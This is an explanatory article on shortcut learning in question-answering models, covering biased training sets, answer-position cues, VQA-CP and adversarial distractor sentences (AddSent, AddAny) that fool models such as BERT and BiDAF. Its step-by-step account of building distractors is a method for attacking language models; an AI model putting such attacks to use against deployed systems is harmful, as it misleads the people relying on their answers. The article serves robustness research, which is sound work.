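# Training question-answering models on false cues: what the experiments show about shortcut learning

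## Question answering, cues and the logic of the experiments

Question answering is the task of correctly answering a question asked in ordinary language. In one form of the task, called reading comprehension, a computer model receives a question and a passage that contains the information needed to answer it. From 2016 on, researchers trained neural networks on collections of about a hundred thousand such questions, and by the end of 2018 the best networks scored higher than people on the best-known collection. Some researchers doubted that the networks understood much of what they read. Questions can have features that give the answer away, such as when the answer is always in the first sentence of the passage, and a network that uses such a feature will score well without the skill the test was meant to measure.

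Experimenters can study shortcut learning by planting a cue in the training data. They train a model on questions where the cue always points to the right answer, then test it on questions where the cue points elsewhere. Sometimes they also introduce a cue by accident, through extra training meant to make the model harder to fool.

### Tasks, datasets and scores

Two task formats recur in this research. In extractive question answering, the model marks a span of words in the passage as its answer. In multiple-choice question answering, it picks one of several given options.

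Most of the extractive work uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers, people who take small jobs online, to read paragraphs from Wikipedia, write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers. They collected 107,785 questions on 536 articles. They urged workers to use their own words and blocked copying from the paragraph. This guards against questions that repeat the wording of the sentence containing the answer, but not against other giveaways.

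RACE, a collection of English exams from China for pupils aged 12 to 18, is a common source of multiple-choice questions. *EMBRACE* (2023) gives its size as 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, each with four options, one of them correct. *RACE* (2017) presents it as the first large dataset of questions from exams that teachers use to test people. Models are scored on accuracy, the share of questions they get right, and blind guessing earns 25%.

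Extractive answers need something more forgiving, because two readers can agree on an answer and still highlight slightly different words. Rajpurkar and colleagues use two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree completely with a reference answer. F1 measures word overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "Prague" and the model marks "city of Prague". Exact match gives nothing. For F1, one of the model's three words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3, and the model found the only word there was to find, so recall is 1:

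$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 1}{\frac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5$$

Where a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues computed the human score the same way, treating one worker's answer as a prediction and marking it against the other workers' answers, which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The human score therefore mostly measures how well people agree on where an answer begins and ends, and a network that scores higher may have learned the workers' highlighting habits rather than a better way of reading.

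### Fine-tuning and the models

The strongest version of BERT scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, above the 91.2 listed for people on the leaderboard of the time. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) split the training into two stages. In pre-training, the network is trained on a large amount of unlabelled text to fill in words that the researchers have hidden. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the pre-trained network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using labelled examples of a single task. This second stage takes little computation, and half an hour on one specialised processor was enough for SQuAD.

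For an extractive task, fine-tuning adds very little machinery. The network already turns each word *i* of the passage into a list of numbers, a vector *T<sub>i</sub>*, that depends on the words around it and on the question. Devlin and colleagues add one vector *S* for "the answer starts here" and another, *E*, for "the answer ends here". The probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

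with the same formula for the end, and the model returns the span whose start and end score highest together. When there are options to choose from, the model reads the text once with each option attached, gives each combination a score and takes the highest.

Extractive and multiple-choice question answering allow different shortcuts. In the extractive format, the answer is a span of the passage, so a model can guess it using any cue that makes some positions more likely than others. In the multiple-choice format, the model scores each option, and nothing in the set-up forces that score to depend on the passage.

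These experiments mainly used three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) presented BiDAF in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. It has about 2.6 million parameters and learns the task from SQuAD, starting with only ready-made word vectors. BERT came in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design but trained it for longer and on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16.

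All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and size may not be the only difference that matters. In the university lecture *Dataset Bias and Spurious Correlations*, Durrett argues that fine-tuning puts many of the bad habits into a model, and that a GPT model can do well without any training on a dataset because it is not overfit to that dataset's patterns. If he is right, results on fine-tuned models are weaker evidence about models that people simply prompt. A prompted model could still have picked up bad habits elsewhere.

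### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a superficial feature of the input that predicts the answer in some data without being a reason for it; many papers call it a spurious feature. A shortcut is a rule that answers questions by using a cue instead of the skill the dataset was meant to test. Take this invented passage:

> Edith Marlow built the harbour at Tarn in 1884. The sea wall ran for half a mile. Ships stopped calling in 1931, after a storm broke the wall.

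Someone who can read English will answer "Who gave Tarn its harbour?" by seeing that building a harbour for a town is a way of giving it one. Two shortcuts get there without that step. One looks for the answer in the first sentence. The other notes that "who" asks for a person and takes the only person in the passage. With other questions on the same passage the two come apart:

| Question | Answer | "Look in the first sentence" | "Take the only phrase of the right type" |
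|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave Tarn its harbour? | Edith Marlow | works | works |
| When did Tarn get its harbour? | 1884 | works | fails (two years to choose from) |
| When did ships give the harbour up? | 1931 | fails | fails |

A question that a given shortcut answers correctly is a shortcut example for that shortcut, and a question that it does not is an anti-shortcut example. The labels always belong to a pair, a question and a shortcut: the 1884 question is a shortcut example for the first rule and an anti-shortcut example for the other. (Strictly, the first-sentence rule finds only the sentence and not the words within it. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, count a question as a shortcut example for this rule whenever the answer lies in the first sentence.)

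Real datasets contain many such questions. Durrett gives the example of a SQuAD-style question about which degree Martin Luther received on October 19, 1512. The passage mentions only one degree, so the words "what degree" are enough to find the answer, without the date or even Luther's name. In multiple-choice questions, the cue can be a single word. Shinoda and colleagues looked for words whose presence in an option predicts better than chance whether that option is right or wrong. In RACE, the strongest such word was "and".

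The shortcut gap is a model's score on shortcut examples minus its score on anti-shortcut examples. A model that scores 80 F1 on shortcut examples and 50 on anti-shortcut examples has a gap of 30 points. The gap alone is weak evidence that the model uses the shortcut, because anti-shortcut examples may be harder. For example, any reader has more chances to make a mistake in a passage with two dates than in a passage with one.

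### Why an ordinary test misses the shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave shortcut learning its standard definition. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the usual benchmarks but fails to carry over to harder tests, such as the conditions of real use. Shortcut learning occurs when training produces such a rule.

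Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures perfectly, using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer distinguished stars from moons. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the rule to learn. People bring that expectation, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the "intended" solution is in the eye of the beholder.

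Researchers usually make a test set by setting aside part of the data at random. Rajpurkar and colleagues shuffled their articles and put 80% into the training set, 10% into a development set for use along the way and 10% into the test set, so any habits the crowdworkers had appear in all three parts. If 95 of every 100 questions in a dataset have their answer in the first sentence, a model that has learned always to look there, and is good at picking the right words from it, will score about 95% on the test. A model that reads properly and makes an ordinary number of mistakes might score the same, so the average score doesn't distinguish the two. A larger dataset from the same source won't help, because it has the same habits in it.

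Someone who suspects that the first sentence is the cue could examine the other five questions separately, and much of the research does this. But this method requires suspecting a particular cue in advance, and it doesn't work if the cue holds for every question in the test set.

Another remedy is an out-of-distribution test, which uses a dataset of a different origin from the training data. For instance, a model trained on SQuAD might be tested on science questions. A low score is a warning sign, but it does little to identify the cause, because the topics, style and length of the passages change along with the cue.

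### What "adversarial" can mean

The word "adversarial" covers several things in this literature, and they are easy to mix up.

An adversarial example is a test question altered to fool a model without changing the right answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The answer in the passage is Prague. They added a distractor sentence to the passage about Tadakatsu, who moved to Chicago in 1881. A person still answers Prague. Researchers use such examples only to test a model after training.

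Adversarial training adds altered questions of this kind to the training data, in the hope that the model will learn to resist them. Jia and Liang also tried this, and for comparison they trained a second model on only the original questions.

A biased training set, unlike adversarial training, is meant to make a model rely on a false cue. The experimenter selects or edits questions so that a chosen cue predicts the answer in all or most of them. The resulting model is not intended for practical use, but shows how a network responds to the cue. For example, models trained only on questions answered in the first sentence of a passage go on to look for every answer there. Adversarial training can have the same effect by accident if the altered questions contain a regularity that their author overlooked.

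### The experiment in four steps

With these terms in place, the basic design is short.

1. Choose a cue and write down a rule that decides, for any question, whether the cue gives the right answer. Shinoda and colleagues prefer fixed rules to the common alternative, which is to hide part of the input from a model and see which questions it still gets right, because the outcome of that procedure changes with the model and with the random numbers used in training.
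2. Build a training set in which the cue works. One can keep only the questions that pass the rule, or edit questions until they do.
3. Train one model on this set and another, the control, on an equal number of questions from the same source without the bias.
4. Test both models on questions where the cue fails, and for comparison on questions where it works.

Selecting examples keeps the text natural, but the selected examples may also differ in other ways. For example, questions about first sentences may ask more often about definitions and founding dates. Editing them changes less at a time but can make the prose odd.

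The control must train on as many questions as the biased model because selection reduces the number of questions, and a model trained on fewer questions tends to do worse everywhere. Without an equal-sized control, a low score could come from either the cue or the smaller training set. The control also helps show how much of the shortcut gap arises because the questions are harder where the cue fails. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the biased model scores 85 where the cue works and 40 where it fails, while the control scores 82 and 76. The control's gap of 6 points is roughly the effect of the harder questions. The biased model's gap is 45 points, and the extra 39 points come from its training set. Because results vary between runs of the same training, careful studies repeat the whole experiment. Shinoda and colleagues train each model five times from different random starting points.

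If every training question were like "Who gave Tarn its harbour?", a model could have learned to look in the first sentence, to pick the only person in the passage, or some of both. A bad score on the 1931 question would be consistent with any of these. To find out which rule the model learned, the test needs a question like the one about 1884, where one rule works and the other fails.

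## Training on questions whose answers all sit in one place

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) built a biased training set by keeping only the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage. They trained BiDAF, BERT and XLNet on this set. XLNet is a pre-trained network from 2019 that represents the distances between words, whereas BERT represents each word's position. As a control, they trained the same three networks on 28,263 questions picked at random. All the networks then answered SQuAD's 10,570 development questions, about a third of which have their answer in the first sentence. The last two rows of the table are for edited versions of the biased set.

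| Training set | BiDAF (F1) | BERT (F1) | XLNet (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87,599 questions | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| 28,263 random questions (control) | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| 28,263 questions answered in the first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, each passage cut to its first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, sentences of each passage shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

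Removing two thirds of the training questions at random lowered BERT's score by less than four points. When the remaining third was instead chosen so that the answers all sat in the same place, the score fell by another 47.6 points.

BERT did not get worse at everything. On the 3,637 development questions with an answer in the first sentence, the biased model scored 85.81, and on the other 6,933 it scored 12.12. Weighting the two by the number of questions gives back the overall score:

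$$\frac{3637 \times 85.81 + 6933 \times 12.12}{10570} = 37.48$$

So the model could still pick the right words out of a first sentence. If the test set had been drawn at random from the biased set, the 85.81 would have been the only result. It would not have looked suspicious, since it is a little above the control's score on the full development set.

Hardly any of the 73.7-point gap between 85.81 and 12.12 can come from questions about later sentences being harder, because BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 on the first-sentence questions and 88.61 on the others. About a third of SQuAD's training answers are in the first sentence, but that skew does no visible harm here, since the model's two scores are almost equal.

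BiDAF showed the same pattern, scoring 72.91 on first-sentence questions and 4.34 on the rest. For XLNet, Ko and colleagues report 87.24 and 16.77. Weighted by the number of questions in each group, these average about 41.0, not the 45.27 they report for the whole set, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. This affects their claim that XLNet's use of distances partly protects it. Compared with its control, XLNet lost 43 points if the overall score is 45.27. If the score is 41.0, it lost 47 points, about as many as BERT.

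### Cutting and shuffling the passages

Most of the drop comes from the position of the answers rather than from the kind of question asked about first sentences. To separate the two, the experiment kept the questions and answers the same but shuffled the sentences of each training passage, so that the answer could appear anywhere. BERT then scored 81.90, recovering 44.4 of the 47.6 points lost. The kind of question and the oddness of scrambled prose together account for roughly the three points that remain.

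The result of cutting the passages is more surprising. A network trained on only the first sentence of each passage scored 81.18 on full-length passages, even though the cut left each answer at the same word position. If the network simply learned that answers come early, it should have been able to learn that from the cut passages too.

The likely reason is how these networks train. Each word in the passage competes with all the others to be the start of the answer, so training on full passages repeatedly lowers the scores of later words, which the network can easily recognise by their position. Cut passages have no later words whose scores training can lower. If this explanation is right, the damage comes from showing the network thousands of later sentences that never contain an answer. Ko and colleagues say instead that the distribution of answer positions matters relative to the maximum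 input length, but the two explanations are compatible.

They don't recommend either edit as a cure. A network could still pick up finer word-level patterns, and it can't learn to combine information from several sentences if the training passages are cut short or out of order.

### The cue inside BERT

BERT starts with a vector for each word and revises it layer by layer, mixing in information from the rest of the text. Ko and colleagues also measured how much of the original word remains at each layer, using the cosine similarity between the first vector and the revised one. This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers averaged it over the development passages for each word position.

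At the last layer, the biased BERT had higher similarities at the start of the passage than BERT trained on all of SQuAD, and its similarities dropped after the first few words. Ranking the words by similarity also matched the model's own ranking of likely answer starts much more closely in the biased model than in the unbiased one, especially in the last few layers. The paper concludes that the biased model relies heavily on the first few words.

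This is decent evidence of where the two networks differ, but weaker evidence of what causes the wrong answers. When the same researchers added a training penalty to even out the similarities across positions, F1 rose only from 37.48 to 39.96. If the uneven similarities caused the wrong answers, F1 would probably have risen more, unless the penalty was too weak to remove them.

### Other sentences and other datasets

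Unlike later sentences, the first sentence always begins at word one. Ko and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers only in the second sentence, the third, the fourth, and the fifth or later. BERT scored 43.14, 52.89, 58.01 and 66.69, respectively. The harm shrank as the answers moved later, even though the training sets mostly got smaller too, from 20,593 questions for the second sentence to 10,379 for the fourth and 12,610 for the last set. Their explanation is that sentence boundaries blur. A fifth sentence can begin at very different points in different passages, so the answers spread over many word positions. The last set also mixes several sentences. This would fit a network that has learned to favor a region of the text rather than a particular sentence number.

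BiDAF's scores fell instead, from 25.74 for the second sentence to 16.50 for the fourth and 19.65 for the last set. There were no random controls of matching size this time. BiDAF learns the task almost from scratch, and its scores dropped more than BERT's when the random sample replaced the full training set, so a shortage of examples may explain some of the low scores here.

The same gap in the design affects the results on two other datasets, NewsQA (questions about CNN articles) and NaturalQuestions (queries people typed into Google). For each, the experimenters made two equally large training sets, one with answers only in the first sentence and one with answers only in later sentences.

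| BERT trained on | NewsQA (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| The full training set | 69.94 | 78.79 |
| First-sentence answers only | 27.99 | 56.79 |
| Answers in any other sentence | 56.15 | 49.59 |

The biased sets had 17,000 questions each for NewsQA and 40,000 each for NaturalQuestions. Without a random sample of the same size, it is hard to say how much of each drop is due to position. The scores of 27.99 and 56.15, however, come from sets of equal size. The answers in the bottom row could be almost anywhere. It seems that a network also does worse after learning that one particular place never holds the answer, at least when many of the test answers are there.

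A more recent experiment has the missing controls, though for a related task. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained networks to rank documents by relevance to a query. They had a language model write queries answered only by the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article, and kept a query only if three other models picked the same part. They made four training sets of about 40,940 examples, one for each part and one with an even mix. All eight networks, from BERT to a model with 1.1 billion parameters, ranked documents best when the relevant text was in the same part of the document as in the training examples.

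The effect was smaller than in question answering. On queries made from SQuAD, BERT's score at the worst position was 28% below its score at the best after training on beginnings, 53% below after training on ends, and 14% below after training on the even mix. Before this training, those of the eight networks that read the whole text at once, as BERT does, mildly favoured the beginning, and those that read from left to right favoured the end. After it, the rankings of all eight followed the training data, so the preference is unlikely to be mainly a quirk of one design.

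### Position relative to the question's words

An answer also has a position relative to the words that the passage shares with the question. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, define relative position *d* as the distance from the answer to the nearest shared word, including small words such as "in". It is negative if the shared word comes before the answer, positive if it comes after, and zero if it is part of the answer. For example, one SQuAD question asks in what year the granting of doctorate degrees first occurred at Notre Dame, and the passage has "This changed in 1924". The shared word "in" comes directly before the answer, "1924", so *d* = −1.

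They trained BERT on subsets of SQuAD in which *d* was always negative (33,256 questions), always zero (21,266) or always positive (25,191), and scored it on development questions grouped by *d*. (A fourth subset had *d* equal to 1 or −1.)

| BERT trained on | F1 where *d* = −1 | F1 where *d* = 0 | F1 where *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 |
| Shared word before the answer | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 |
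| Shared word in the answer | 73.11 | 82.85 | 67.72 |
| Shared word after the answer | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 |

The comparison model was trained on the whole training set, so part of every loss could come from having fewer questions. But at relative positions it had seen in training, the network lost only two to four points, about what BERT lost on the random sample in the first-sentence experiment. At unseen positions, it lost 16 to 25 points.

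Those losses are serious, though much smaller than the 73.7-point gap that sentence position produced. One possible reason is that a passage usually shares many words with the question, including "in" and "the", so a rule such as "the answer comes right after a shared word" leaves a long list of candidates that the model can narrow down only by reading.

Someone looking through these sets would probably miss the bias, unlike in the first-sentence sets, because the answers appear throughout the passages. Short distances are also more common in SQuAD itself. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scores above 90 when the nearest word shared with the question is one or two words from the answer, and about 82 when it is three or more away. The score may drop because longer distances are rarer in the training data, or because those questions are harder, but we can't tell which from these scores.

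### Image questions with different answer frequencies

The frequency of an answer can also be a cue. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, usually by choosing from a fixed list of common answers. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, noted that models tended to answer "2" to any question that began with "how many" and "white" to any that began with "what color is". This habit improves a model's score when the data is split randomly into training and test sets, because the same answers are common in both.

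They therefore re-divided an existing collection to make a new one, called VQA-CP. They grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, so that all questions beginning "What color is the" with the answer "white" formed one group, and then put each whole group in either training or test. In the first version of VQA-CP, the most frequent answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The procedure also ensured that training covered nearly all the words a model needed. About 95% of the test answers are among the thousand most common training answers, so missing vocabulary can't explain much of a low score.

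Every model tested did far worse on the new split of the data than on the old one. SAN, a widely used network, fell from 55.86% to 26.88%, and MCB, which won the 2016 visual question answering challenge, fell from 60.97% to 34.39%. Scores for all the models fell by about 70% on questions beginning "Is there a", where the usual answer in training was "no" but the correct answer in the test was "yes".

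Unlike the training data in the first-sentence experiment, the VQA-CP training data contain evidence against the cue. "Tennis" is only the most frequent sport in training, so a model that always gave that answer would be wrong about every training picture of another sport, and training would correct it. The networks evidently learned to use the pictures to some degree, since SAN and MCB beat a model given no pictures (20.16%), but they still strongly favoured the common answers.

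This comparison is less clean than Ko's because the old and new divisions differ in their test questions as well as their training questions. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) also identifies problems with using VQA-CP to certify better models. The answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the reverse of those in training, and many methods were tuned on the test set itself. A method can therefore score higher by favouring answers that were rare in training, without looking at the picture any more closely. Even a baseline that guessed at random beat the best published methods on some types of question. Although a low score on VQA-CP is reasonable evidence that a model relies on answer frequencies, a high score is not good evidence that it looks at the picture.

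### Did the network learn anything wrong?

None of the 28,263 questions in the first-sentence training set provides evidence against the cue. If asked when ships gave up the harbour in the invented passage about Tarn, a network that had learned this cue would probably answer 1884 instead of 1931. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the same problem with stars and moons, and conclude that data can't replace assumptions.

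Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, turn this into a small piece of mathematics. They consider a reader that receives several documents, one of which holds the answer to a question *q*. If the wrong documents are independent of one another, the ideal reader gives document *j*, with text *x<sub>j</sub>*, a probability *r<sub>j</sub>* of being the right one, where

$$\log r_j = \log \pi(j) + \log \frac{F_1(x_j \mid q)}{F_{0,j}(x_j \mid q)} + c$$

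Here *π(j)* is the share of training cases in which the answer was in place *j*. The fraction compares how likely the text would be as an answer document with how likely it would be as a wrong document in that place, and *c* is the same for every document. If we apply the formula to sentences instead of documents, *π* in Ko's training set is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for every other. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no amount of evidence from the text can move the ideal reader to a later sentence. By this standard, BERT if anything followed the cue less strictly than it should have.

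The formula also covers cues that nobody planted. If a search engine supplies the wrong documents and the most misleading come first, the formula's second term varies with position, and the ideal reader learns to distrust early documents. If the wrong documents are shuffled and the answer is equally likely to be anywhere, the ideal reader ignores position. Ma and colleagues found the first effect in Vicuna-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, which they fine-tuned on sets of 20 documents. When the answer was in the first document, the model got 53.3% right after training in search-engine order and 62.2% after training on shuffled documents.

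One answer to the objection is that following the cue was correct, given the data, but the network may not have had to follow it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two situations. In the first, the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks, so a model must use it to get the best score on data like its training data. In the second, many different models would score equally well on such data, and only some of them use the cue. They call a training procedure underspecified in the second situation, because optimizing the score doesn't determine which model training produces.

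A rough guess from Ko's figures is that this was a case of underspecification, or very close to it. The biased BERT scored 85.81 on first-sentence questions, and the control scored 85.06 overall. The control's score on first-sentence questions alone is not in the paper, but the two kinds of question were equally easy for the fully trained BERT. If they were equally easy for the control too, knowing where to look added less than a point, and a network that read the whole passage would have done about as well on the biased data.

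D'Amour and colleagues describe the outcome in such cases as arbitrary, and show that it can change even with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The results here fit that description less well, because BiDAF, BERT and XLNet all learned the cue for every sentence position that Ko and colleagues tried. Something in the networks or the training must favour it. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, attribute this to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which "saturates when any clue makes the answer likely". Once a model gives the right answer a high probability, there is little error left to learn from. However, models do not always prefer the superficial rule. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), the base version of RoBERTa was trained on data that fit a surface rule and a linguistic rule equally well, and it leaned towards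 the linguistic one overall.

Ko and colleagues argue that the ability to read should not depend on where answers happen to lie, and that nobody can guarantee that real questions will follow the training distribution. They grant that networks naturally learn strong correlations in their data, and that using position can even raise the score on a test whose answers sit in the same place as in training.

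This is a claim about what the task is for, and it seems right. But accepting it means giving up the idea that the network drew a bad inference from its examples. The network lacked an assumption that people already have, that an answer can be anywhere in a text. Any form of it that BERT got from pre-training did not survive two passes through the biased questions. BERT could still do better with those questions, since it reached 81.64 when trained on the same 28,263 examples with a correction for answer position that Ko and colleagues built into the training.

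## Adversarial training that teaches a new false cue

Adversarial training can accidentally introduce a false cue, unlike the first-sentence cue, which Ko and colleagues introduced deliberately. This can happen because a program that alters every question in the same way creates a pattern that a network can learn.

### How AddSent builds a distractor sentence

Jia and Liang wrote a program called AddSent, which adds one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. The sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

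1. The program changes the question so that a statement based on it can't contradict the right answer. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a set of ready-made word vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program gives up and leaves the passage as it was.
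2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as persons, and assigned one fixed fake answer to each. The fake answer for this question's type is "Central Park".
3. It combines the changed question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
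4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent then tries all the surviving versions on the model being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random, so every model gets the same sentences.

Jia and Liang describe their decision to put the sentence at the end as somewhat arbitrary. In the middle, it could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and at the front, it would replace the topic sentence. The choice made little difference to the test, but it mattered a great deal when they trained on the same sentences.

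### What the sentences did to models and people

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 randomly chosen development questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. The most robust model scored 46.6.

Three crowdworkers also answered each question, and their majority answer was scored. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but this exaggerates how much the added sentences misled them. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and people are likely to make a mistake in one of five attempts even if the added sentence doesn't mislead them. Under AddOneSent, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost about 29 points on average.

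Jia and Liang examined four models closely. In 96.6% of the cases where the added distractor sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3%.

The likely cause is a shortcut in which the model picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, note that most SQuAD answers are in a sentence built much like the question, so ordinary training rarely penalises this shortcut. Jia and Liang's results fit this explanation. Among the questions that the strongest version of BiDAF still got right under attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The attack was also less likely to cause errors on short questions. Changing one word of a short question removes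 much of its overlap with the distractor, while a long question still shares many words with it.

Another program, AddAny, searches for ten-word strings that lower a model's score, using common English words and words from the question. The strings are ungrammatical gibberish, but they lowered the average F1 of the four models from 75.7 to 6.7.

### Retraining BiDAF on the distractors

For adversarial training, Jia and Liang couldn't afford to run the full AddSent procedure on the training set, so they ran only the first three steps, which produced one rough distractor with uncorrected grammar for each training question. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered questions together, and trained a control on the originals alone.

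| Test questions | Trained on originals (F1) | Trained on originals and distractors (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model scored twice as high as the control under AddSent and almost as high on unaltered questions. If Jia and Liang had stopped after the second row, they could have reported that adversarial training solves most of the problem.

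AddSentMod changes the attack in two ways. It puts the distractor at the front of the passage instead of the end, and it uses a different list of fake answers, so the fake person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither change should matter to a model that has learned to check whether a sentence answers the question. But retraining raised the score by only 4.9 points on AddSentMod, compared with 35.6 on the original attack. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had apparently just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

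The retrained model probably learned a narrower rule than "ignore the last sentence". Some SQuAD answers are in the last sentence of an unaltered passage, and a model that ignored all last sentences would get those questions wrong. The retrained model lost only 0.7 points on unaltered questions. Half of its training examples were unaltered, so training also favored using last sentences that looked normal. The model may have ignored a last sentence only when it contained a familiar fake answer or closely echoed the question.

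The model probably did not rely mainly on bad grammar to recognize distractors. It was trained on uncorrected distractors but also did well on the AddSent test, whose distractors crowdworkers had corrected.

### Separating position from fake answers

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so its score can't show which of them the model relied on. Wang and Bansal separated the two. They used a stronger version of BiDAF, with additions that included word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. It was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard in early 2018. They trained it on data in which 20% of the questions were altered, then tested it with distractors in different places.

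| Training data | No distractor | Last | First | Random place | First, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The network in the first row, which never trained on distractors, does about equally badly on all four attacks, so none of them is much harder than the others. The differences in the second row must therefore come from the training. Moving the distractor from last to first lowered the score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5. With both changes, the second network scored 4.9 points higher than the one trained on SQuAD alone, the same gain as in Jia and Liang's experiment with a weaker model.

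The split between 28 and 5 depends on the order of the changes. Wang and Bansal moved the distractor to the front before they changed the fake answers, and changing the answers might have had a different effect with the distractor still at the end. But a separate comparison gives a similar figure. A network trained on the fixed list of fake answers lost 3.7 points when the test used a new list, while one trained on varied fake answers lost 0.4.

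AddSentDiverse, the program used for the third row, removes both regularities. It inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage and uses a real answer of the same type from elsewhere in SQuAD as the fake answer. The network trained on its output scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four attacks. It did slightly worse than the AddSent-trained network when the distractor came last, presumably because it couldn't rely on the distractor's position.

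### How placement in training changes the result

Wang and Bansal also trained the network on distractors in several fixed places and tested each version with the distractor last and first.

| Place of the distractor in training | F1 with distractor last | F1 with distractor first |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Always third | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Always sixth | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Middle of the passage | 74.74 | 74.33 |
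| Always last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

They explain this pattern with a simple model of what the network learns. It reads the passage in both directions, so it can learn how far the distractor tends to be from the front and from the back. In a passage of *n* sentences, the suspicion that falls on sentence *a* is

$$P_{s_a} = P(X = a) + P(Y = n - a)$$

where *X* is the distractor's place in the training passages, counted from the front, and *Y* is the number of sentences after it. (Wang and Bansal call this a probability, but the sum can exceed 1.) If the distractor always came last in training, *Y* was always 0. The last sentence of any new passage then gets a score of at least 1. Sentence *a* anywhere else gets only the share of training passages that were *a* sentences long, which is close to zero for the first sentence. Random placement spreads suspicion almost evenly.

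Wang and Bansal also used the formula to predict two results in advance. They calculated that a network trained with distractors in third place would do slightly better when the test distractor came last than when it came first, and that training with distractors in sixth place would make this difference much larger. Many SQuAD passages are short, and in a passage of five sentences a distractor in sixth place is also the last sentence. The measured differences were 2.7 and 13.3 points. The formula is still only a rough model. For example, it treats the two ends of the passage alike, but when the distractor moved to the other end, the network trained on last sentences lost 28 points and the one trained on first sentences lost 20.

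### What varied distractors don't settle

The network trained on AddSentDiverse may have learned to compare the details of a sentence with those of the question, as a careful reader would. But all the distractors in Wang and Bansal's training and test sets are built in the same basic way, by restating the question with a word or two changed and adding a fake answer.

The network can't have learned to ignore every sentence that resembles the question, because such sentences usually hold the answer in unaltered SQuAD, where it scored 83.49. It could still have learned to ignore those that also contain a name found nowhere else in the passage. That rule would work on every attack in the table but fail on an ordinary passage that mentions the right person only once.

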